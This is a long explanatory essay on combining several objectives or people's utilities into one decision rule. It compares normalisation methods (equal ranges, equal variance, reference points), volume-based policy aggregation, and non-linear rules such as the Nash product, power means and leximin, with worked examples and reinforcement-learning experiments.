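People find it hard to take ranges into account when they set weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes on an objective and found that subjects adjusted the objective's weight by less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995) ran two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Parnell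 and Trainor's students said they understood swing weights but then went back to rating importance.

Parnell and Trainor responded with a table that has columns for importance and rows for the range of variation. An objective that ranks higher than another on one of these and at least as high on the other must get a higher weight. The US Army used the table in a 2005 study of about 100 bases, and three experienced analysts needed several hours to develop it. The table makes people consider the range, but they still have to rate importance separately.

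### Equal ranges

Some deciders have no firm trade-offs to report, and when the utilities belong to different people, there may be nobody who can answer for all of them. Normalisation methods replace the decider's answers with a formula. The simplest rescales each utility to run from 0 to 1:

*u*′ = (*u* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A, B and C then score (1, 0), (0.27, 0.86) and (0, 1). B wins with a total of 1.13, and A and C get 1 each. In swing-weighting terms, this scaling gives every objective's swing 100 points without asking anyone how much each swing matters.

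In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that, for people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, this rule is the only one that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, because comparing the strength of people's preferences between two options requires information about other options.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule by adding one condition to a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Ann values a move from *q* to *p* as much as an increase from 40% to 70% in her chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst. Her strength of preference is then 0.3. If Bob prefers *q* to *p* with the same strength and everyone else is indifferent, the condition requires *p* and *q* to be equally good overall. The weights on the rescaled utilities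 must therefore be equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats everyone as equally capable of well-being, even if people are not, and defend it as an ethical judgement.

No similar ethical judgement supports giving objectives equal ranges. In the car example, the method makes a trivial difference in safety count as much as the whole difference in price. If the cars cost between £10,000 and £30,000 and their safety ratings run from 90 to 91, one point of safety becomes worth £20,000.

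### How a bad option can change the winner

Suppose someone adds option D, which scores (9, 0). A is better on both objectives, so nobody should choose D. But D lowers the minimum on the second objective from 1 to 0, and the rescaled totals change:

| Option | Scores | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 1.00 | **1.22** |
| B | (6, 4) | **1.13** | 1.16 |
| C | (4.5, 4.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
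| D | (9, 0) | – | 0.82 |

Adding D widens the range of the second objective, which lowers the value of each point on it from 5.5/3.5, or 1.57, points on the first objective to 5.5/4.5, or 1.22. B beats A only if this exchange rate is above 1.33, so A now wins.

Decision analysts call this rank reversal, and the Borda count has the same weakness. Parnell and Trainor quote a warning from Craig Kirkwood's 1997 textbook that changing the range used for each objective can change the ranking. Kirkwood's remedy is to use swing weights. Someone who gave the second swing 90 points when it ran from 1 to 4.5 should give it about 116 when it runs from 0 to 4.5. B then still beats A, by 130 to 126. The ranking reverses only if the weights stay the same while the ranges change, the mistake people tended to make in the experiments.

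Peitler and Schlag (2024) explain in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* which added options can change the ranking of the existing ones when the ranges come from the available options. An added option changes nothing if each person finds it exactly as good as some option, or some lottery over options, that was already available. D doesn't meet this condition because its second score is below every existing one. A different dominated option, scoring (9, 1), would not have changed the ranking of A, B and C.

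Another way to stop the reversal is to calculate the ranges from every conceivable option instead of only the available ones. Peitler and Schlag prove that each version is the only rule meeting its own set of conditions, and they illustrate the need for a wider set of options with an example from Pearce. Option *x* gives four children 1,001 toys each and leaves a fifth to die of a painful illness, while *y* gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If *x* and *y* are the only options considered, rescaling gives *x* a total of 4 and *y* a total of 1. If the ranges also include outcomes in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy is a tiny part of each child's range, and *y* has the higher total.

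The wider version is hard to apply because someone has to decide what is conceivable. A reservoir operator who includes the worst flood imaginable will make all realistic differences in flood risk look negligible.

If scores are rescaled to the available options and there are only two, the better option on each objective gets 1 and the worse gets 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* to show that any method that renormalises for each set of options can produce cycles. With equal weights, Gaertner's engineer would get the same cycle as under majority voting.

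### Equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. This person assigns a probability to each theory and wants to choose the action with the highest expected value, which requires a common scale for the theories. MacAskill and colleagues suggest the same methods might help a government weigh goods with no common measure, such as well-being and the environment.

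They reject equal ranges because the method depends only on each theory's extreme values. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Under equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as the worst possible catastrophe is on the first. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001%. The same problem can arise with objectives, because a pass-or-fail objective puts every option at one end or the other of its range, while a typical difference on an objective with a few extreme values covers only a small part of the range.

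Their alternative is to divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

*u*′ = (*u* − mean) / standard deviation

This gives every theory or objective the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For A, B and C, the standard deviation is about 2.32 on the first objective and 1.55 on the second. A point on the second objective is then worth 1.50 points on the first, and B wins.

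MacAskill and colleagues want equally probable theories to have an "equal say". This rules out some formulas, such as making the distance from the mean to the best option equal for every theory. Suppose one theory scores four options 0, 10, 10 and 10, and another scores them 10, 0, 0 and 0. The two disagree completely and should cancel out. But the mean is 2.5 points below the best score in the first theory and 7.5 below it in the second, so this formula would give the first theory three times the weight of the second.

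A theory has no influence if it gives every option the same score, so MacAskill and colleagues' geometrical argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With two options, a theory that scores them −4 and 1 is five times as far away as one that scores them 3 and 4, because its scores differ by 5 rather than 1. For any fixed number of options, straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. But measuring distance by the largest difference on any one option leads back to equal ranges, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct.

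Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose a theory's probability rises slightly. The chance that this reverses the overall ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between them according to that theory. The theory's gain from such a reversal is also proportional to the gap, so its expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance. Theories with equal variance therefore gain equally from a small increase in probability, provided nothing is known in advance about which options the other theories favour. This is a better argument for equal variance because it explains why the gaps should be squared.

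Equal variance is even more sensitive to the list of options than equal ranges. Adding D lowers the exchange rate from 1.50 to 1.16, so A wins here too. Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, points out that listing an option twice can also change the result. For example, if three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the first two tie under equal variance. Listing (0, 1) twice changes the standard deviations to 0.43 and 0.5, and (1, 0) wins by 2.31 to 2. Equal ranges would still give a tie, because a duplicate cannot change a minimum or maximum.

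MacAskill and colleagues avoid cycles by calculating the variance across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each was before the person had any evidence. They accept that this would be hard in practice. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a different problem, which is that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds credible.

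It is also doubtful that objectives should have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and it is even clearer that one can't be unfair to an objective. A buyer who doesn't care much about paint colour has no reason to give it as much influence as safety. Equal variance is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the trade-offs, but any firm judgement about them should override it.

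### Reference points

A scale can also come from two reference outcomes. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a general method that gives a "good" option a utility of 1 and a "bad" option a utility of 0. These are usually, but not necessarily, the best and worst options. If the reference levels on both objectives stay at 0 and 10 whatever options are available, a point on either objective is worth the same, so A beats B with or without D.

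The references are hard to choose. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. One possible reference is a world with one person, where the two theories measure the same thing. If their scales agreed there, total utilitarianism would decide almost every real choice that affects the size of the population, because in a world of eight billion people, improving one life by one unit raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. Making the scales agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people would instead give almost all the influence to average utilitarianism.

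A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes scaling the theories so that an extra dollar is worth the same under each one. If money hardly matters under a theory, that theory would get a very large weight, because the method divides its utilities by the tiny value of a dollar. Using a broad basket of resources instead of money would reduce this problem.

For one person's objectives, the method works well if the decision-maker finds the reference improvements equally valuable, in which case it is swing weighting with fixed levels. Rules such as the product of utilities also need a meaningful zero point. Smith and colleagues list the choice of zero as an open question for reinforcement learning, and suggest using "the default course of the world" as the zero for objectives that limit side effects.

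The next table compares the methods by their exchange rates, meaning how many points on the first objective equal one point on the second. A wins if the rate is below 1.33, and B wins if it is between 1.33 and 3.

| Method | Exchange rate without D | Winner | Exchange rate with D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1.57 | B | 1.22 | A |
| Equal variance | 1.50 | B | 1.16 | A |
| Reference levels of 0 and 10 | 1.00 | A | 1.00 | A |
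| Swing weights, starting from an answer of 90 | 1.41 | B | 1.41 | B |

Even small differences in normalisation can change the combined weights. To find a shared policy for heart transplants, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights of several stakeholders, after scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to the same total. Another option is to make each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose one person puts all the weight on the first of two objectives and another weights both equally. The first objective's average weight is then about 2.4 times the second's with the paper's method, and 3 times with the other.

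### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid choosing a common scale. They consider several people with different reward functions for one reinforcement learning system. Everyone agrees on which states the system can be in, which actions are available and how likely each action is to lead to each state. A program can estimate someone's rewards by observing their behaviour, but it can't learn the scale, because doubling all of that person's rewards leaves their best policy unchanged. It can, however, change which policy has the highest total reward across everyone.

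Voting needs only rankings, so it avoids this problem, but there are far too many policies to list. In a system with 243 states and 6 actions, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ policies that always take the same action in the same state, and infinitely many that choose actions at random.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A person's expected return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the person's reward for that action in that state, so all policies with the same return lie on a flat slice through the solid. The policies that the person likes less than a given policy lie on one side of its slice, and that side's share of the total volume is the policy's rank for that person. For example, a policy with a rank of 80% is better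 for that person than four-fifths of all policies by volume. Changing the unit or zero of someone's rewards does not change these ranks.

Familiar voting rules then have natural counterparts:

- The Borda count chooses the policy with the highest sum of ranks.
- Approval voting sets a threshold, such as 90%, and chooses the policy that reaches it for the most people.
- Maximum quantile fairness chooses the policy whose lowest rank is as high as possible.

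Some policy always has a rank of at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, for everyone, no matter how many people there are or how much they disagree. The body's centre of gravity is one such policy, because any flat cut through the centre leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose a system has one state and three actions, and each of three people dislikes a different action. Choosing each action a third of the time gives everyone a rank of 4/9, or 44%, and any other policy gives someone a lower rank. With more actions and people, this figure falls towards 37%.

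The centre does not depend on people's preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues search for the policy with the highest guaranteed rank. They guess a rank, work out the return each person needs to reach it, and check whether any policy gives everyone enough. They then raise or lower the guess. A computer can do each check easily once it has estimated the volumes. A policy that gives everyone a rank of at least *q* also gets at least a fraction *q* of the highest possible Borda score, because nobody's rank can exceed 100%.

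Under approval voting, the winning policy is easy to find when the threshold is below 37%, since some policy satisfies everyone. Above 87.5%, finding it is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. At 100%, people approve only of their own best policies, and even a good approximation is hard to find. The proof builds a system with one state for each pair of people in conflict, where the only choice is which of the two to satisfy. Finding the most popular policy then means finding the largest group with no conflicts among its members, which is known to be hard. It is not yet known how hard the Borda count is to compute. Standard optimisation software can handle these rules for problems of moderate size.

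Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector can visit at most one at a time and neglected warehouses are likely to have accidents. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The researchers randomly varied the scale of people's penalties in both versions. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of people's returns. Both measures use returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

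| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | **0.54** | 0.10 | **0.68** |
| Maximum quantile fairness | **0.02** | **0.54** | **0.06** | 0.65 |

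The rules based on volume did much better, but the comparison favours them because the sum and the minimum used the randomly scaled returns, while Alamdari and colleagues judged the results by returns rescaled to equal ranges. They did not test the obvious competitor, a sum of the rescaled returns. The experiment shows that arbitrary scales are harmful, but not that volume works better than relative utilitarianism. The approval and quantile rules can also leave many policies tied, and they break these ties by the highest sum of returns, which again requires a scale.

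Volume also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose there is one state, and one person wants action 1 while another wants action 2. Maximum quantile fairness takes each action half the time. If the designer splits action 2 into two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, the body changes from a line to a triangle, and most of the triangle's area lies towards action 2. The rule now takes action 1 only 29% of the time, although neither person's preferences have changed. Duplicates cause the same problem under equal variance, because both methods measure a preference against the whole set of options.

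*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) uses the same geometric description of policies, but to search the body for the policy that is best according to a chosen social welfare function of people's costs. This approach can compute such policies efficiently when the function has a suitable shape, but the designer has to make the costs comparable first.

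## When is a non-linear rule better than a weighted sum?

Even with well-chosen scales, some options lose under every possible set of weights. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example in which a robot taxi serves two neighbourhoods, the rides in each are a separate objective, and the option that serves both always loses. The taxi starts in the first neighbourhood with three time steps left before it has to recharge. It can give three rides there, for a return vector of (3, 0); drive to the second neighbourhood and give two rides, for (0, 2); or give one ride in each, for (1, 1).

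With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the policies (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) score 3*w*, 2 − 2*w* and 1. The balanced policy, (1, 1), beats (3, 0) only if *w* is below 1/3 and beats (0, 2) only if *w* is above 1/2, so no value of *w* makes it win. The Nash product selects it because its product is 1 and the other two products are 0.

The balanced policy is on the Pareto front because neither of the others dominates it. But on a graph with one objective on each axis, it lies below the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2). Weighted sums can select options where the front bulges outwards, but not options in a dent like this one. Options A, B and C from the first example lie on an outward bulge, so each won for some range of weights.

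Where suitable weights exist, a non-linear rule can save the designer from finding them. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) shows that the Nash product implicitly gives each objective a weight of 1 divided by its score in the best option. For B, which scores (6, 4), the weights are 1/6 and 1/4. With these weights, the weighted sum is 2 for B, 1.92 for A and 1.88 for C. An objective with a lower score gets a larger weight, and the weights adjust when the available options change.

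Using the same weights in a weighted sum is less reliable. The FairDICE paper describes an agent with two actions, worth (1, 4) and (3, 1). If the agent may randomise, the product is highest when it takes the first action 58% of the time, for an average of (1.83, 2.75). The implicit weights are about 0.55 and 0.36, and both actions score 2 with these weights. The weighted sum therefore ranks all mixtures of the two actions equally, although the product is 5.04 for the best mixture and 3 for always taking the second action.

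### The main families of rules

The table lists the most common alternatives to a weighted sum. In the Gini row, *v* is the weight on the lower of the two scores. In the threshold row, *t* is the level of the second objective above which improvements stop counting.

| Rule | How it compares options | Choice among A, B and C | Choice for the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | ((*x*₁^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*)/*n*)^(1/*r*) | A if *r* is above 0.77, C if it is below −4.7, otherwise B | (1, 1) if *r* is below 0.63, otherwise (3, 0) |
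| Generalised Gini | *v* × lower score + (1 − *v*) × higher score | A if *v* is below 4/7, C if it is above 3/4, otherwise B | (1, 1) if *v* is above 2/3, otherwise (3, 0) |
| Leximin | Worst score, then second-worst | C | (1, 1) |
| Threshold | Second score capped at *t*, then first score | A if *t* is at most 1, C if it is above 4, otherwise B | (1, 1) if *t* is above 0 and at most 1 |
| Lexicographic priority | Second score, then first score | C | (0, 2) |

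Power means rank options as the plain sum does at *r* = 1 and as the Nash product does when *r* approaches 0. As *r* falls without limit, they approach the minimum. B wins over a wide range of *r*, so a designer who finds both the sum and the minimum too extreme hardly needs to choose an exact value.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists the usual conditions behind this family. Higher scores must count as better. Swapping two people's scores, or multiplying everyone's score by the same number, must not change how options rank. The comparison of two options must also ignore anyone who does equally well under both. According to *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021), a theorem of Debreu and Gorman shows that conditions of this kind leave only rules that add up powers or logarithms of the scores.

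The Pigou–Dalton principle narrows the family further. It requires an option to rank higher after part of a higher score is moved to a lower one, provided the higher score doesn't become the lower. For example, moving half a point turns (6, 4) into (5.5, 4.5). The sum stays at 10, but the product rises from 24 to 24.75. Power means satisfy the principle for positive scores if *r* is below 1.

The generalised Gini rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest and assigns them decreasing weights, so the lowest score gets the largest weight. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use it in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* because it respects Pareto dominance, treats everyone alike and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle.

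However, the Gini rule can let a tied objective decide the result. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from the lowest score to the highest, and two flats score (1, 6) and (2, 4.25) on rent and quiet. If both score 0 for daylight, the second flat wins by 8.25 to 8. If both score 10, the first wins by 25 to 24.5, because the weight on rent rises from 2 to 3 and the weight on quiet from 1 to 2. A tenant might care more or less about quiet in a brighter flat, but probably not because the order of the scores has changed.

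Leximin gives the worst score absolute priority. The condition behind it is Hammond equity, which *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) states formally. Suppose two options differ for only two people, and both of one option's scores for them lie strictly between the other's. Hammond equity requires the option with the narrower gap to be at least as good, however much the better-off person loses.

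For two people, this condition implies leximin when combined with equal treatment and Pareto dominance. Take C, with scores (4.5, 4.5), and B, with (6, 4). An option scoring (4.4, 4.3) has both scores between B's, so the condition makes it at least as good as B. C dominates that option, so C is better than B. The same argument applies whenever one option has a higher worst score and a lower best score than the other. If its best score is at least as high, Pareto dominance shows directly that it is better.

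Thresholds and lexicographic priority do not treat objectives equally. A rule that caps the safety score at a threshold and then compares cost gives safety absolute priority up to that level and none above it. Unlike strict lexicographic priority, it can choose a middling option such as B. But if two options cost the same and both pass the threshold, the rule treats them as tied even if one is much safer. A designer can avoid this by using the uncapped safety score to break ties.

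### The Nash product and bargaining

The best-known argument for multiplying utilities comes from John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. Two people can agree on any of the available outcomes, or on a lottery between them, and each gets a utility of 0 if they fail to agree. Nash imposed four conditions on the agreement:

- Pareto optimality: no other available outcome Pareto-dominates the agreement.
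- Symmetry: if exchanging the two people would leave the set of available utilities unchanged, both get the same utility.
- Independence of units: changing the unit of one person's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the two people did not choose does not change the agreement.

The last condition has the same name as Arrow's, but it is about the choice from a set of options as it shrinks, while Arrow's is about the ranking of each pair.

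To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person a utility of 1. Then no available pair of utilities can total more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that pair and otherwise (1, 1). Near (1, 1), a small change alters the product by about as much as it alters the sum, so the lottery's product would exceed 1, which is already the largest possible.

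Now suppose that every pair of non-negative utilities totalling at most 2 were available. This larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Removing the extra outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so it remains the agreement. By independence of units, the outcome with the largest product is therefore the agreement in the original units.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the idea from bargaining to ranking all of a society's options. They replace the failed agreement with an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone, and prove that only the Nash rule satisfies their criteria. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, list those criteria as Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity and continuity. A plain sum of comparable utilities could satisfy all four, but it is excluded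 here because the inputs are people's preferences over lotteries, which do not provide a common unit, although the origin provides a zero point.

Independence of units is the most useful of Nash's conditions for combining objectives, and symmetry is the least useful. Without symmetry, the remaining conditions lead only to a weighted product, and the designer still has to choose the exponents.

The zero is also harder to justify for objectives than for people. In a negotiation, it can be set at what each person gets if there is no agreement, but objectives such as flood protection have no natural equivalent. A designer could use the worst possible level of each objective instead. But the further the zero lies below the available options, the more the product behaves like a sum. In the earlier example, adding 20 to every score was enough to make the product choose A.

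### Do objectives deserve fair treatment?

d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, writes that each model in social choice theory needs its own set of axioms. The conditions above come from a model in which the scores measure how well people's lives are going, and several of them lose their justification when the scores measure objectives.

Pareto dominance still applies when the rule combines objectives instead of people's preferences, as long as a higher score on each objective is always better. Equal treatment applies only if the scales already express each objective's importance. If they don't, a power mean can include a separate weight for each objective, applied after its score is raised to the chosen power. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes this weighted family.

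The Pigou–Dalton principle needs a different defence when it is applied to objectives instead of people. Among people, it means that a benefit should go to whoever has less. Objectives can't be badly off in the way people can, but improvements often matter less as an objective gets better. A second smoke alarm, for example, is worth less than the first. A rule that favours balance is sensible when returns diminish in this way, but it can be harmful when they don't. For example, it could lead a town that wants two bridges, but can afford only one, to build half of each.

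Fairness between objectives can be a strange goal, as two of Siddique and colleagues' experiments show. In one task, an agent collects gold and gems worth 1 each and stones worth 0.4. The fair result is an even collection of all three, but someone who wants valuable things has no reason to want equal amounts. Another task balances the population densities of sea otters and the abalone they eat. Conservationists want both species to survive, which doesn't require equal densities. A threshold for each species would express their aim better.

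Hammond equity is the hardest condition to defend when applied to objectives rather than people. Suppose one reservoir plan scores 39 for flood protection and 95 for irrigation, and another scores 40 and 41. The condition requires the second plan to be at least as good, so gaining one point of flood protection makes up for losing 54 points of irrigation. Some people would accept a similar sacrifice to help the worst-off person in a society, but few would accept it merely because flood protection had the lower score.

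The requirement to ignore objectives on which the options tie is useful because it keeps comparisons simple. When a rule combines people's preferences, this means that people with nothing at stake don't affect the choice. But when a rule combines objectives, the requirement also rules out interactions between them, such as those between a product's launch date, quality and price.

### Which rule do people prefer?

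In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements fit the sum or the Nash product. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department was consulting the public on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or costs, or increased years of life, depending on the version. In one scenario, one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product.

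The main test used 18 scenarios in which the product and the sum selected different proposals. Each scenario was presented in four contexts, and three people answered each version. Of the 216 responses, 116 favoured the product's choice, 37 favoured the sum's, and 63 favoured neither. Among other groups of participants, who also saw charts of the proposals, 145 to 165 of the 216 responses per group favoured the product's choice and 24 to 38 favoured the sum's. More responses favoured the product's choice even among people who saw only a chart designed to make the sums visible.

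The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people chose it in only 56 of 132 responses without charts, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, they chose it in between 85 and 100.

Participants also preferred the product's result to the minimum's. The researchers then tested a sum with a penalty for inequality, varying the penalty from zero to the point where only inequality counted. Wherever this rule gave a different result from the product, participants favoured the product's result.

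These results are fairly strong evidence that people dislike proposals that leave one group with almost nothing. They are weaker evidence that people multiply the groups' benefits together, and Moore and colleagues don't claim that they do. The product's recommendations depend on where zero is set, and the lowest benefit in these scenarios was 1. If each group saved another $100 under both proposals, the product would favour the unequal one, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. The experiment didn't test whether people would also change their minds.

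The experiment provides less evidence about objectives, because asking people for a compromise between groups can lead them to think about fairness. Moore and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a burger but also cares about animals. They note that the same formulas apply to this case, but the assumptions behind them may not.

The choice of rule changed the result in a minority of cases. The sum and the product disagreed in 17% of randomly generated scenarios. They disagreed in about 1.5% of cases (1,521 of 98,694) in data from a project that weighs values for and against an action, and in about 0.7% (89 of 12,600) in the Moral Machine data, which record people's views on whom a self-driving car should save.

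### Is the shape of the rule the problem, or the weights?

An early test of non-linear rules for AI safety suggests that designers can mistake bad weights for a flaw in the weighted sum itself. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) studied agents that had to complete simple tasks without causing side effects, such as dropping bottles, leaving doors open or pushing a box into a corner. One objective rewarded finishing quickly and the other penalised side effects. The researchers judged the agents by a separate measure hidden from the agents.

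Their preferred rule, SFELLA, transforms each score before adding. A positive score *x* becomes ln(*x* + 1), and a negative one becomes 1 − e^(−*x*). A gain of 3 therefore counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19. They compared SFELLA with an equally weighted sum and with a threshold rule. Each agent learned for 5,000 attempts at a task, and they repeated every experiment 100 times. The table shows average performance after learning. Its second column comes from a further test in which they multiplied the side-effect penalties by 100.

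| Task | Plain sum | Sum with penalties × 100 | Threshold | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Pushing a box | −4.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.62 | 43.63 | 43.64 |

The plain sum did badly on three of the four tasks, but with a weight of 100 on side effects it matched or nearly matched the best rule on all four. In the doors task, the agent needs two extra moves to close the doors behind it, and the plain sum gave too little weight to closing them. The non-linear rules worked with the original scales on more tasks, which is useful if nobody knows the right weight. But SFELLA failed to solve the box task without rescaling, and Smith and colleagues report mixed evidence that it copes better with changes of scale.

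The shape of the rule affected learning. In the breakable bottles task, SFELLA averaged 6.54 during training and the threshold rule averaged 1.81. The threshold rule ignores speed until the agent is safe enough, so an agent that was still exploring sometimes stopped trying to finish the task.

A further experiment showed the danger of discounting gains too heavily. An older rule scored each objective as −e^(−*x*), which stays below zero, so large gains add almost nothing to the score. After the researchers raised the value of gold in a foraging task, agents using this rule spent 40 of the last 5,000 time steps collecting it, while SFELLA agents spent 258.

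FairDICE gives a more favourable example of a non-linear rule. It learns only from a fixed set of past behaviour and adjusts the implicit weights as it learns. In one test, an agent had to reach three goals in a building with four rooms, using records of 300 random walks. Maximising the total return led it mainly to the nearest goal and gave a Jain's fairness index of 0.50. This index is 1 when all three returns are equal and 1/3 when only one is above zero. Maximising the Nash product raised the index to 0.996 and reduced the total return only from 0.086 to 0.082.

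Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested FairDICE on five simulated robots with two objectives each, such as speed and energy efficiency. Its Nash product was about as high as that of the best of 30 weightings of existing methods, or higher, and it didn't need to search over weightings. This is a convincing practical advantage for someone who already wants to maximise the product, but it is not evidence that a robot's owner should value speed and energy in that way.

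Siddique and colleagues trained their agents to maximise a Gini score, so the fact that these agents scored higher on it than agents trained with weighted sums mainly shows that the training worked. Hypervolume is a more independent measure, and it grows as a set of policies covers more of the possible trade-offs. On the resource-collection task, their best method had a hypervolume of 24.4, against 17.5 for the best competitor. On the other two tasks, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

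They also argue that a designer can find the best policy for a Gini rule among the policies that are best for some weighted sum. This is true only if the agent may randomise. In the taxi example, a Gini rule with a weight of 0.8 on the lower score gives (1, 1) a score of 1, (3, 0) a score of 0.6 and (0, 2) a score of 0.4, so it prefers (1, 1), which no weighted sum selects.

### A few policies for many rules

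A designer who can't decide on a power mean may not need to choose one. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a small portfolio of policies that contains, for every power up to 1, a policy that achieves at least a chosen fraction of the highest possible power mean. For A, B and C, B alone is enough if the designer accepts 88%. It has 10/11 (about 91%) of the highest sum, 4/4.5 (about 89%) of the highest minimum, and at least 88% of the highest power mean for the powers in between.

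The algorithm starts at a very negative power. With 12 groups of people and a target of 90%, this is about −24, which is close enough to the minimum that one policy also covers all lower powers. The algorithm then searches upwards for a power up to which this policy is sure to reach 90%, computes a new best policy there, and repeats until the power reaches 1. The number of policies needed depends on the target and on the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, but the researchers' upper limit on this number does not grow with the number of groups.

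They tested the method on disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, a telephone health programme for mothers in India, and a taxi serving four routes. For disaster relief, one policy guaranteed 71% of the best result under every power, two guaranteed 90% and four guaranteed 99.8%. For the health programme, a single policy guaranteed 92%. No task needed more than 10 policies to get close to 100%. In each case, they compared policies from a fixed collection they had already trained, so a better policy may exist outside it.

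This approach turns an abstract argument about powers into a choice between a few concrete policies. Staff at the health programme can look at what each policy would do for older or less educated mothers. But the method assumes that all inputs count equally. A designer combining objectives of unequal importance would have to fix the weights first, or cover many weights as well as many powers.

### The case for adding

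In reinforcement learning, the strongest practical argument for a weighted sum is that an agent can ignore the past. Suppose an agent has already collected (0, 10) and can now choose between policies that will add (1, 1) or (10, 0). With a weighted sum, past rewards add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the choice. Peng and colleagues point out that with the Nash product, (1, 1) looks better if only future rewards count, but the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100. The agent therefore has to remember what it has collected, and may need to act differently in the same situation depending on which objective is behind.

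Standard methods stop working with a non-linear rule because they give each situation a single value. Peng and colleagues solve the problem approximately by treating the rewards collected so far as part of the situation and rounding them to a grid. The computing time is manageable for smooth rules and a small, fixed number of objectives. But a grid with 100 steps per objective has 10,000 cells for two objectives and 100 trillion for seven.

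Weighted sums are also good approximations when the options are similar. If every available plan scores close to (6, 4), a sum with weights of 1/6 and 1/4 will usually rank the plans as the Nash product does. The choice between the two rules matters more when some plans score close to zero on one objective.

The other main defence of the weighted sum comes from expected-utility arguments such as Harsanyi's theorem, but these support adding utilities rather than raw scores. If the taxi's owner values rides in each neighbourhood by the square root of their number, the utilities add up to 1.73 for (3, 0), 1.41 for (0, 2) and 2 for (1, 1), so the balanced policy wins under a plain sum. The Nash product and the other power means also amount to adding transformed scores. The minimum, leximin and the Gini rule do not, so they conflict more with those arguments.

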